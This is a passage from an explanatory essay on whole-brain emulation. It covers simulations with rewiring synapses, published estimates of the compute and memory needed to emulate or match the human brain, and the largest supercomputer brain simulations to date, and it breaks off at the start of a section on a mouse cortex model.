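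A program for a slowly changing brain could save up its edits and rebuild its indexes periodically. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) built a model of a monkey's visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, from scratch in about 55 seconds on 32 GPUs. The model needed about 15 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Rebuilding the whole model this way once per simulated hour would add about 0.1% to the running time. Some synapses form within minutes, so the program might need to rebuild more often. Rebuilding every five simulated minutes would add a little over 1%.

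Rewiring across machines takes more bookkeeping. In the scheme that Golosio and colleagues use, each GPU keeps stand-ins for the neurons elsewhere that send it spikes, and the sending GPU keeps a matching list of where its neurons have stand-ins. A new synapse between two GPUs can require new entries on both. Rewiring can also make the work uneven. If one region gains synapses, its machine has more spikes to process, and the others have to wait for it at each step unless the program moves some neurons elsewhere. With fixed connections, the programmer can settle all this in advance. Feng and colleagues' program plans the routes for spikes between machines, and decides which thread updates which neuron, before the run begins. Czappa and colleagues think that earlier large simulations avoided the largest burden of the task by keeping their wiring fixed.

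Rewiring increases the need for memory more than for any other resource. Feng and colleagues save much of the memory by not storing synapses. Their program generates each neuron's connections from a random seed, and when the neuron spikes, it runs the generator again from the same seed to get the same targets, strengths and delays. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original amount. The method works only because the synapses never change. A learned strength depends on the synapse's history, so a program can't regenerate it from a seed. Storing only the synapses that have changed wouldn't help for long, because in a model that learns, nearly all of them would soon change.

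Without the saving, a human-scale model would still fit in the memory of existing machines. At 16 bytes each, 100 trillion records take 1.6 petabytes, and the machines in Feng and colleagues' full run had more than 10 petabytes in total. But an emulation might need more than 16 bytes per synapse, because many learning rules require storing each synapse's recent activity as well as its strength.

### The largest simulations that change

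The largest simulation with rewiring appears to be a 2018 run by Rinke and colleagues, which had a billion neurons, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain. Neuron count alone overstates how close the simulations came to a brain. In the team's 100,000-neuron run, the initial burst of growth created roughly one synapse per neuron, whereas a neuron in the cortex has thousands. Much of the everyday work uses fewer neurons than the billion-neuron run. *Simulation Structural Plasticity*, an undated project page from the German supercomputing network HKHLR, describes simulations of millions of neurons, and the example script in NEST's *structural plasticity* documentation has a thousand.

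Simulators that keep the wiring fixed but let connection strengths change had also reached about a billion neurons by 2018, according to Rinke and colleagues. No simulation at human scale seems to have included changes in either wiring or strength. Feng and colleagues' model has fixed synapses. Golosio and colleagues note that the Digital Brain, another very large model, does not store individual synapses, so it cannot record changes in the strength of each one. No human-scale run so far would meet Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for a minimal brain emulation, which includes the growth and pruning of connections.

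Computing power is only part of the reason. Feng and colleagues say they left plasticity out because there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Fauth and colleagues describe the same gap in more detail. Activity, the size and age of the spine, neighbouring synapses and nearby non-neuronal cells all affect whether a synapse forms or disappears, but nobody can predict exactly when or where that will happen. Researchers can map every connection in a piece of tissue at one moment, or follow a small number of spines for weeks, but they can't yet do both at once. The rules in today's simulations are educated guesses, and the Butz and van Ooyen rule is one of several candidates.

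A program can apply any rewiring rule that someone can write down, but a wrong rule would make the model drift away from the brain it copies, slowly at first and then more noticeably over months or years. This risk is a better objection to emulation than the claim that chips can't rewire themselves.

It is uncertain how much that would matter, because the brain seems to tolerate a lot of random turnover in its synapses. Fauth and colleagues review models in which memories survive while individual synapses come and go. In some, several synapses link the same two neurons, and their total strength stays steady as new ones replace old ones. In others, a memory is stored in a group of strongly connected cells, and it makes little difference which connections hold the group together. If real memories work like this, an emulation would have to reproduce the statistics of rewiring but not the fate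 of each synapse. These are still theories, and testing them would require following a whole circuit over time.

### Artificial networks that rewire during training

Some artificial neural networks already rewire themselves in software. Most artificial neural networks start with connections between all the neurons in neighbouring layers and only adjust the strengths of those connections. In dynamic sparse training, a network has a small fraction of the possible connections and replaces some of them as it learns. One method, deep rewiring (DEEP R), gives each connection a fixed sign, positive or negative. If training would change that sign, the program deletes the connection and creates a new one at random, so the total number stays the same.

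Knight and colleagues used DEEP R on the gesture network, which has 512 neurons in its main layer. They gave it 5% of the possible connections from the input and 1% of those among the 512 neurons. It classified 88.86% of the test gestures correctly, compared with 88.94% for a version with every connection. Sparse networks also trained up to 8 times faster with 5% of the connections and up to 15 times faster with 1%.

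Rewiring doesn't fully explain this gesture network's performance. Knight and colleagues found that rewiring significantly improved most of their sparse networks compared with ones whose random wiring stayed fixed, but the gesture network was one of two exceptions. It also did most of its rewiring in the first 100 rounds of training, and its connections were hardly changing by the end.

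## How much computing power and memory do the estimates call for?

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain run from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page that collects them. (10¹² is a trillion, and each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten.) The range is so wide partly because some people estimated how many FLOP/s it would take to emulate a brain, while others estimated how many would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method.

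### Emulating a brain and doing its work

An emulation has to follow the brain's internal dynamics, so the computing power and memory it needs depend on how much detail it includes. A system that only has to perform the same tasks can skip any detail that doesn't affect the result, and it can use methods the brain doesn't.

A perfectly faithful emulation can take far more computing power than a less faithful one that works well. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives an example from video games. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz, struggled to get one to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, less faithful emulators ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs, with patches for some of the games. Perfect fidelity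 took a computer with a clock about a hundred times faster than those PCs, and most players would hardly have noticed the improvement.

Even an estimate for the tasks alone doesn't give the minimum computing power they require. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the problem to building a bridge with only one existing bridge to study. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. The brain clearly uses more computation than necessary for chess. Byrnes cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's observation that a program can beat any human at chess with much less than an insect's brain. Byrnes estimates that such a program needs a network with fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

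Carlsmith thinks the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, which people often ask for, is ill-defined. Similarly, no particular number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge. You can only ask how many bricks it would take to carry the same traffic, or to copy the bridge's shape.

### Early estimates

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with a billion calculations per second. Scaling this up to the whole brain, he got 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Because he didn't try to copy the retina's cells, this is an estimate of the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks.

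In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied the brain's 100 trillion synapses by 200 calculations per second each, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used computer models of hearing and of the cerebellum to estimate that the brain's tasks require 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. His emulation estimate, for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a person's personality, was up to 10¹⁹.

Like Kurzweil's 1999 estimate and Horgan's figure of a quadrillion operations, most early estimates multiply the number of synapses by the rate of activity. Carlsmith lists nine, including Kurzweil's, ranging from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. They differ mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. They also count different things, such as calculations, bits or "synapse operations", which may not correspond to one FLOP each. Their agreement is weak evidence because they share a formula, and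 if it is wrong, all nine are wrong.

### The 2008 ladder

Sandberg and Bostrom made the most widely cited emulation estimates in their 2008 report, with a separate figure for each level of biological detail. AI Impacts reproduces the three levels that participants at their workshop found most plausible, with the earliest year in which they expected a computer to reach each one:

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Supercomputer | Computer costing $1 million |
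|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages and electric currents within each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | the above, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The full range of estimates runs from 10¹⁵ for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop, most attendees thought emulation would require a level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. Carlsmith warns that people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are unlikely to be representative.

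The first date in the 2008 forecast was only about three years early. Summit, the fastest supercomputer of 2019, reached about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark, and Japan's Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10¹⁸ in 2022.

The second date looks much harder to meet. El Capitan, which entered service in 2024, runs at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so a machine running at 10²² FLOP/s would be about 5,700 times as fast. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak hardware speed has grown about threefold every two years. At that rate it would grow by a factor of about 140 between 2024 and 2033, so engineers would also have to build machines with about forty times as many chips.

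The figures are rough. Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a spiking network doesn't fit the method they seem to use elsewhere in their chart. By that method, a quadrillion synapses, each updated a thousand times a second at ten FLOP per update, would require 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

This calculation also shows why the first estimate on the ladder is so high. It counts computation for every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. If a neuron fires once a second, a synapse receives a spike in only one of the thousand steps in that second. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives needs about a thousandth of the computation, and Carlsmith's main estimate assumes such a program.

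### Counting spikes at synapses

Joe Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used the estimate in a forecast of advanced AI.

He used four methods, and gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. It estimates the cost of modelling the brain's cells in just enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The result is an estimate for the brain's tasks, but it comes from something close to an emulation at the level of neurons. As Carlsmith explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), his summary of the work, a process inside a cell can matter to a task only if it affects the signals that the cell sends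 to others. A model that gets every cell's signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. He divides the total into three parts:

total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling.

The main cost of standard signalling is the number of synapses, times the average firing rate, times the FLOP needed for each spike that arrives at a synapse. Carlsmith's inputs give:

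| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total. The high figure of 100 allows for more complicated effects.

The model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure would be enough to simulate every neuron with a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this much detail unnecessary. Adding the computation for neurons to that for synapses at most doubles the total,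 which makes little difference in a range this wide.

His third input, the FLOP per spike, is the hardest to check. Evidence from the cortex favours the low end of his range for the number of synapses. With 100 trillion synapses and one spike per second, the formula gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Learning is a large source of uncertainty. Carlsmith thinks it may take less computing power than standard signalling, partly because many of the processes involved are slow, so a program can update them less often. But if learning at each synapse depended on ten quantities, each updated 100 times a second at one FLOP per update, 100 trillion synapses would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for learning alone, a thousand times as much as a simple model needs to deliver the spikes.

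The brain has many other ways to send signals. Neurons release molecules that spread through the surrounding tissue, some neurons have direct electrical connections, and glia may help process information. Carlsmith argues that these add little to the FLOP/s needed, because each is slower than a spike, less precisely targeted, less common, or less clearly relevant to the tasks. He doesn't claim that they are unimportant.

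His range could still be too low. In 2020 a team led by David Beniaguev trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of one detailed model neuron, and running a similar network for every neuron in the brain might take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The range could also be too high. Neurons are noisy and many do similar things, so a model may not need to represent each one.

Applying the same kind of counting to a computer chip gives another reason to suspect that the estimate for the brain is too high. If we counted one operation each time one of the 208 billion transistors in Nvidia's Blackwell could switch, at a billion times a second, we would credit the chip with 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, tens of thousands of times the arithmetic it actually does. Counting events at synapses may inflate the brain's figure in a similar way. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate more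 convincing than the reasons for a higher one, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate and scales up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light, and signals when something expected fails to appear. The retina alone may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, based on recent neural networks that predict its output, which is at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

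Estimates for the retina have to be multiplied by a thousand to a million to cover the whole brain, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. Scaled this way, Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and the neural networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low, because he is unsure how the networks would scale up to a full retina and they may use far more computation than the task requires.

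His other starting point is image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Two guesses then lead to a figure for the brain:

- How much more computation would it take to be as good as a person? Such networks make mistakes that people don't, take smaller images than the eye does, and know fewer categories. Carlsmith's middle guess is 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s.
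- How much of the brain does the equivalent work? The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons but does much else besides recognising objects. His middle guess is 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain.

Dividing 10¹² by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. More extreme guesses give a range of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up", and I would not use the results to choose between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶.

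The researcher Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in 2019, using systems for image recognition, speech recognition and translation. He concluded that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably exceeds the brain's basic capacity. Both his estimate and Carlsmith's depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain's work is about as difficult as the parts AI can match.

### Energy and communication

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least

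*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, because you can't recover two numbers from their sum. If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer running on the same power as the brain could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with the circuits that present chips use for multiplication.

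This limit doesn't strictly cap the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. The brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and in theory a system can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. A digital computer that imitated such a system might need more FLOP/s than the limit allows.

The brain probably operates far below the limit. Byrnes quotes Carlsmith's figure that a typical spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times *kT*, enough energy to erase more than ten billion bits. Much of that energy goes into pumping charged particles so that the spike can travel along the axon, a process that carries a signal without computing anything. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain's tasks need far fewer FLOP/s than the limit, though not all agreed.

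The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how much information it moves. AI Impacts used a benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer can follow links through a random network. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain scores between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. With the same ratio, the brain would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

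But there's little reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio of computation to communication. Engineers design supercomputers with a great deal of arithmetic hardware relative to their communication links. AI Impacts says it has not investigated how similar the brain's ratio is likely to be. Christiano made a looser comparison with a single V100, a GPU released in 2017, and judged that the brain's communication capacity was no better than the chip's. This suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, a hundred to several thousand times below the estimate from TEPS.

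### How confident is Carlsmith?

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He gives a probability of less than 10% that the tasks require more than 10²¹. These are degrees of personal confidence rather than the results of a statistical calculation, and he adds several reservations:

- The figures assume the right software, which "may be very hard to create". Training an AI system also takes far more computation than running it once it is trained.
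- They assume enough memory and fast enough communication to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.
- The experts he spoke to were not a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who expect low requirements.
- Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. Some start from simple models of neurons and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that anything can be left out.

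The last disagreement accounts for much of the gap between low and high estimates. Nobody can yet measure all of a living neuron's inputs and outputs at once, so the evidence rarely gives either side reason to change its view. Carlsmith distinguishes between doing neuroscience and betting on what it will find. A neuroscientist may be right to insist on proof before leaving out a mechanism, even one that will probably turn out not to matter.

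### The case for less

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks Carlsmith's numbers are too cautious. He considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on what it would take to run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, a few years after people have learned how to build one. He gives a 75% probability that a single gaming PC from January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, would be enough.

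He makes three changes to the mechanistic estimate. He uses 100 trillion synapses rather than a quadrillion, because he traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to the familiar mistake of applying a cortical average to every neuron. He favours 0.1 spikes per second over one, though he keeps a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second. He also allows one FLOP per spike.

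Byrnes then argues that AI wouldn't need to simulate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly on its processor, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which works but is thousands of times slower. Similarly, a programmer who understood the brain's learning methods could write them directly for a chip. Byrnes guesses that this would save a factor of about 100, but admits that he gives no justification for the number.

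The analogy is a good reason to expect some saving, but it doesn't help much in estimating how large the saving would be. We know what a calculator is for, so we can discard everything else about it. Nobody knows the brain's methods well enough to do the same, and Byrnes worries most that AI researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with many times more computation. When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was higher than his estimate, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for AI on a par with humans, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes notes that the site set a lower standard of ability than he did.

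### The 2025 calculations

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues re-examined the computing requirements of emulation for two cases. The simpler case uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a type of point neuron that adds up its inputs while its voltage slowly drains away. The more complex case divides each neuron into five connected compartments, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and gives the synapses a short-term memory of recent spikes.

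A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond, so simulating 86 billion of them in real time would take 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A Hodgkin–Huxley compartment can take a thousand FLOP per simulated millisecond, so five compartments per neuron would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Synapses can require much more computation than neurons. A conventional program updates each synapse every tenth of a millisecond, which for 100 trillion synapses means 10¹⁸ updates per second, each with several operations. Zanichelli and colleagues find that an event-driven program, which works on a synapse only when a spike arrives, cuts the total computation by a few orders of magnitude, even if the neurons still need constant updating. The saving shrinks in dense networks with a lot of activity, because the program must track so many events.

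According to the estimates, one modern GPU could handle the nervous system of a roundworm or a fruit fly, and a fairly small cluster of GPUs could handle a mouse brain. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, could handle it. In theory, Colossus can perform more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, whereas the supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers.

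These figures cover less than a full emulation. Neither case includes lasting changes in the strength of synapses, so the emulated brain couldn't form new memories, and neither would meet the same authors' standard for a minimal brain emulation. Both also leave out glia and the chemicals that regulate whole groups of neurons. The figures cover running a model but not fitting its parameters to a real brain, which would take additional computation. Zanichelli and colleagues think that amount varies too much to estimate.

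### Memory for the synapses

Suppose that an emulation stores each synapse in 8 bytes, half the size of the records assumed earlier for rewiring. This works if each machine uses its own short numbering for the neurons it holds and stores strengths and delays less precisely. For 100 trillion synapses,

100 trillion × 8 bytes = 800 terabytes.

The synapses would fill the memory of 10,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The neurons add little to the total, because 86 billion point neurons at 20 bytes each take less than 2 terabytes.

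The result changes in proportion to the assumptions:

| Synapses | Bytes per synapse | Memory | GPUs with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 1 (a coarse strength only) | 100 terabytes | 1,250 |
| 100 trillion | 8 | 800 terabytes | 10,000 |
| 100 trillion | 16 | 1.6 petabytes | 20,000 |
| 1 quadrillion | 8 | 8 petabytes | 100,000 |

Existing machines can hold all of these amounts in memory. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, nearly seven times the 800 terabytes, and Colossus has about 8 petabytes. Memory was a more serious obstacle in the past. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic strengths. Since he didn't have that much memory, his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

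The storage estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's report start at about the same level, 5 × 10¹⁵ bits (625 terabytes). They rise to about 10²⁸ bits for the most detailed models, which no foreseeable computer could hold.

For a simple emulation, memory determines the size of the machine more than arithmetic does. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks, but storing the synapses would take 10,000 H100s. Together they would perform 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, far more than an efficient spiking model should need.

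### Does an AI need that much memory?

A system that only performs the brain's tasks might need much less. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He guesses that OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it contains about 100 times as much knowledge of vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any person has. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then take up about one gigabyte. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about ten gigabytes.

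Byrnes argues that the brain might need a thousand synapses to store one bit because synapses also do the computing. A program can store a rule for detecting edges once and apply it everywhere in an image, but the visual cortex probably has to learn the rule separately for each part of the field of view. More generally, if the brain uses a piece of information in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses for it.

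Byrnes later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might compress to 3 gigabytes, but Peek also knew phone books, which compress less well. The new limit is about a hundredth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes kept his 75% probability, but the change matters more to his example than he acknowledges, because an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and could not hold a brain's knowledge if it came anywhere near the new limit.

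The AI researcher Jacob Cannell raised two objections to an early draft. He thought it implausible that a language model stores 100 times as much as a person, since people are more capable. He also argued that the more tightly a system compresses information, the more computation it needs to use that information. A machine with little memory might therefore need many more FLOP/s than Byrnes allows.

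Byrnes replies that people outperform language models by working out things they don't already know, which depends on how they learn rather than how much they have stored. Against the second objection, he compares the computation GPT-3 uses to process and learn from a piece of text with what the language areas of the brain would use in a third of a second. GPT-3 uses about a tenth as much, so its compact storage doesn't seem to require extra computation. The comparison is only suggestive, because it assumes that the two accomplish similar amounts of thinking. Byrnes also came to accept that learning requires spare capacity, since a system has to keep track of many possible ideas while it works out which are right. So even if a brain's useful knowledge is small, acquiring it can take much more memory than storing it.

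None of this reduces the memory an emulation needs, because the emulation still has to keep a record of each synapse, even if a thousand synapses together store one bit.

### The estimates beside today's machines

For each estimate, the last column of this table names a machine whose peak speed is at least as high as the estimate's highest figure. The machines are the V100 (10¹⁴ FLOP/s), the H100 (10¹⁵), Fugaku (4 × 10¹⁷), El Capitan (1.74 × 10¹⁸) and Colossus (10²⁰).

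| Estimate | For emulation or tasks | FLOP/s | Fast enough on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | tasks | 10¹⁴ | one V100 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | tasks | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Fugaku |
| Kurzweil, 2005, hearing and cerebellum | tasks | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | one H100 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, personality | emulation | up to 10¹⁹ | Colossus |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | emulation | 10¹⁸ | El Capitan |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | emulation | 10²² | none |
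| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | emulation | 10²⁵ | none |
| Drexler | tasks | below 10¹⁵ | one H100 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | tasks | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | Fugaku |
| Carlsmith, retina, from Moravec's figure | tasks | 10¹²–10¹⁵ | one H100 |
| Carlsmith, retina, from neural networks | tasks | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ | Colossus |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | tasks | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ | Fugaku |
| Carlsmith, energy limit | tasks | at most 7 × 10²¹ | none |
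| AI Impacts, communication | tasks | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ | Fugaku |
| Christiano, communication | tasks | 10¹⁴ or less | one V100 |
| Byrnes | tasks | 10¹⁴ or less | one V100 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | emulation | within about 10²⁰ | Colossus |

Existing machines meet every estimate of what the brain's tasks require except the energy limit, which is an upper bound rather than a best guess. In theory, they could also emulate the brain at the level of spiking neurons, but programs that spend most of their time fetching data run well below peak speed. Emulation at the level of electrophysiology would take about a hundred machines like Colossus, and emulation at the level of the metabolome would take about 100,000.

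## What have supercomputers simulated so far?

Supercomputers have run networks with as many neurons as the human brain and about 100 trillion synapses, the low end of estimates for a human brain. The neurons in these networks are simple, and programs generated their connections largely at random, so none is a copy of anyone's brain. Simulations with more detailed neurons have covered much smaller brains.

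The table lists the main simulations. The slowdown factor is the number of seconds the computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity, so a factor of 1 is real time.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | point neurons | Blue Gene/P | roughly 100 to 1,000 |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | model of a chip's neurons | Sequoia | 1,542 |
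| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point neurons | K computer | 2,400 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | point neurons | K computer | 578 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point neurons | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments each | Fugaku | 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point neurons | LineShine | cannot be stated |

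### IBM and the K computer

In 2009 a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex. It used point neurons, and its synapses changed strength with use. Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, called the announcement "a scam" in a letter to IBM that he copied to reporters. His model neurons each had hundreds of electrical compartments, and he thought Modha's neurons were too simple to support any comparison with a cat.

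In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung makes the same complaint about Markram's own project, Blue Brain. He argues that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, so a simulation needs a clear test of success, which Blue Brain lacked. Markram's team also guessed at the wiring by assuming that wherever an axon touches a dendrite, a synapse forms with some probability. Researchers had already found cases where this rule fails in real brains.

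IBM's 2012 simulation had about six times as many neurons as the human brain. It consisted of two billion copies of a small circuit from the company's neuromorphic designs, each with 256 neurons and a grid of connections that were either present or absent. IBM said this was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain. It is good evidence that a supercomputer can hold that many parts, but it has little to do with neuroscience.

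Researchers from Japan and Germany used the K computer, then Japan's fastest, for a similar test of capacity in 2013. Their network had 2% as many neurons as the brain, connected at random, and took 40 minutes to simulate for one second of activity. Later, Tadashi Yamazaki's group used the same computer to run a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, nearly 80% of the brain's total. Cerebellar neurons have so few inputs that this network needed only half as many synapses as the 2013 one. It produced plausible activity patterns for a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene.

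### The Digital Brain

The Digital Brain, from Fudan University in Shanghai, was the first of these models to combine 86 billion neurons with wiring based on scans of a living person. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) describes the system. The person scanned was the paper's senior author.

The team divided his brain into 23,863 small blocks called voxels. They estimated the number of neurons in each voxel from its amount of grey matter, and the probability of a connection between each pair of voxels from a type of scan that traces the brain's bundles of axons. The program then drew individual synapses at random according to these probabilities.

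The published total of 47.8 trillion synapses may overstate the number of connections. Lu and colleagues give each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs, or 100 in the cerebellum, which comes to 23.9 trillion, half the published figure. The total may count each connection twice because the model gives it two kinds of receptor, one fast and one slow. Both figures are well below 100 trillion.

The simulation ran more slowly when the network was more active. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. Even at the faster speed, simulating a day would take more than two months. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, point out that many brain diseases develop over weeks or months, so researchers would ideally run simulations much faster than real time.

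Slow simulations are also hard to fit to data, because fitting means running a model repeatedly with different settings. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, mention a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex that needs about six days on large clusters to simulate ten minutes of activity. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting a smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron. They then drew the full-size network's synaptic strengths from the fitted distributions.

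After fitting, the simulated signals closely matched those in the resting scans, with an average correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). This is less impressive than it sounds, because the program had continually adjusted the model to follow those same signals.

The team also tested the model on a task in which the scanned man looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were, 30 times in all. The model couldn't see the pictures, so the researchers adjusted the input to its primary visual area until the activity there matched the man's scan, then let the signals spread. The correlation between the simulated activity and the real scan averaged 0.53 across the whole brain and was 0.35 in the brainstem. A statistical model trained on the man's real brain activity could predict his ratings from the simulated activity with a correlation of 0.575. Some information about his response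 therefore spread through the simulated network in a usable form, although the network did not rate the pictures itself.

Wang and Aimone consider this the first simulation on such a scale to combine biological measurements with a cognitive task, though they say the experiments show the brain only "in broad strokes". They estimate that the simulation had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing power of a machine that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. From this they infer that the largest computers are roughly big enough to model every synapse. A simulation of that size would still run far slower than real time.

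### A mouse cortex in finer detail

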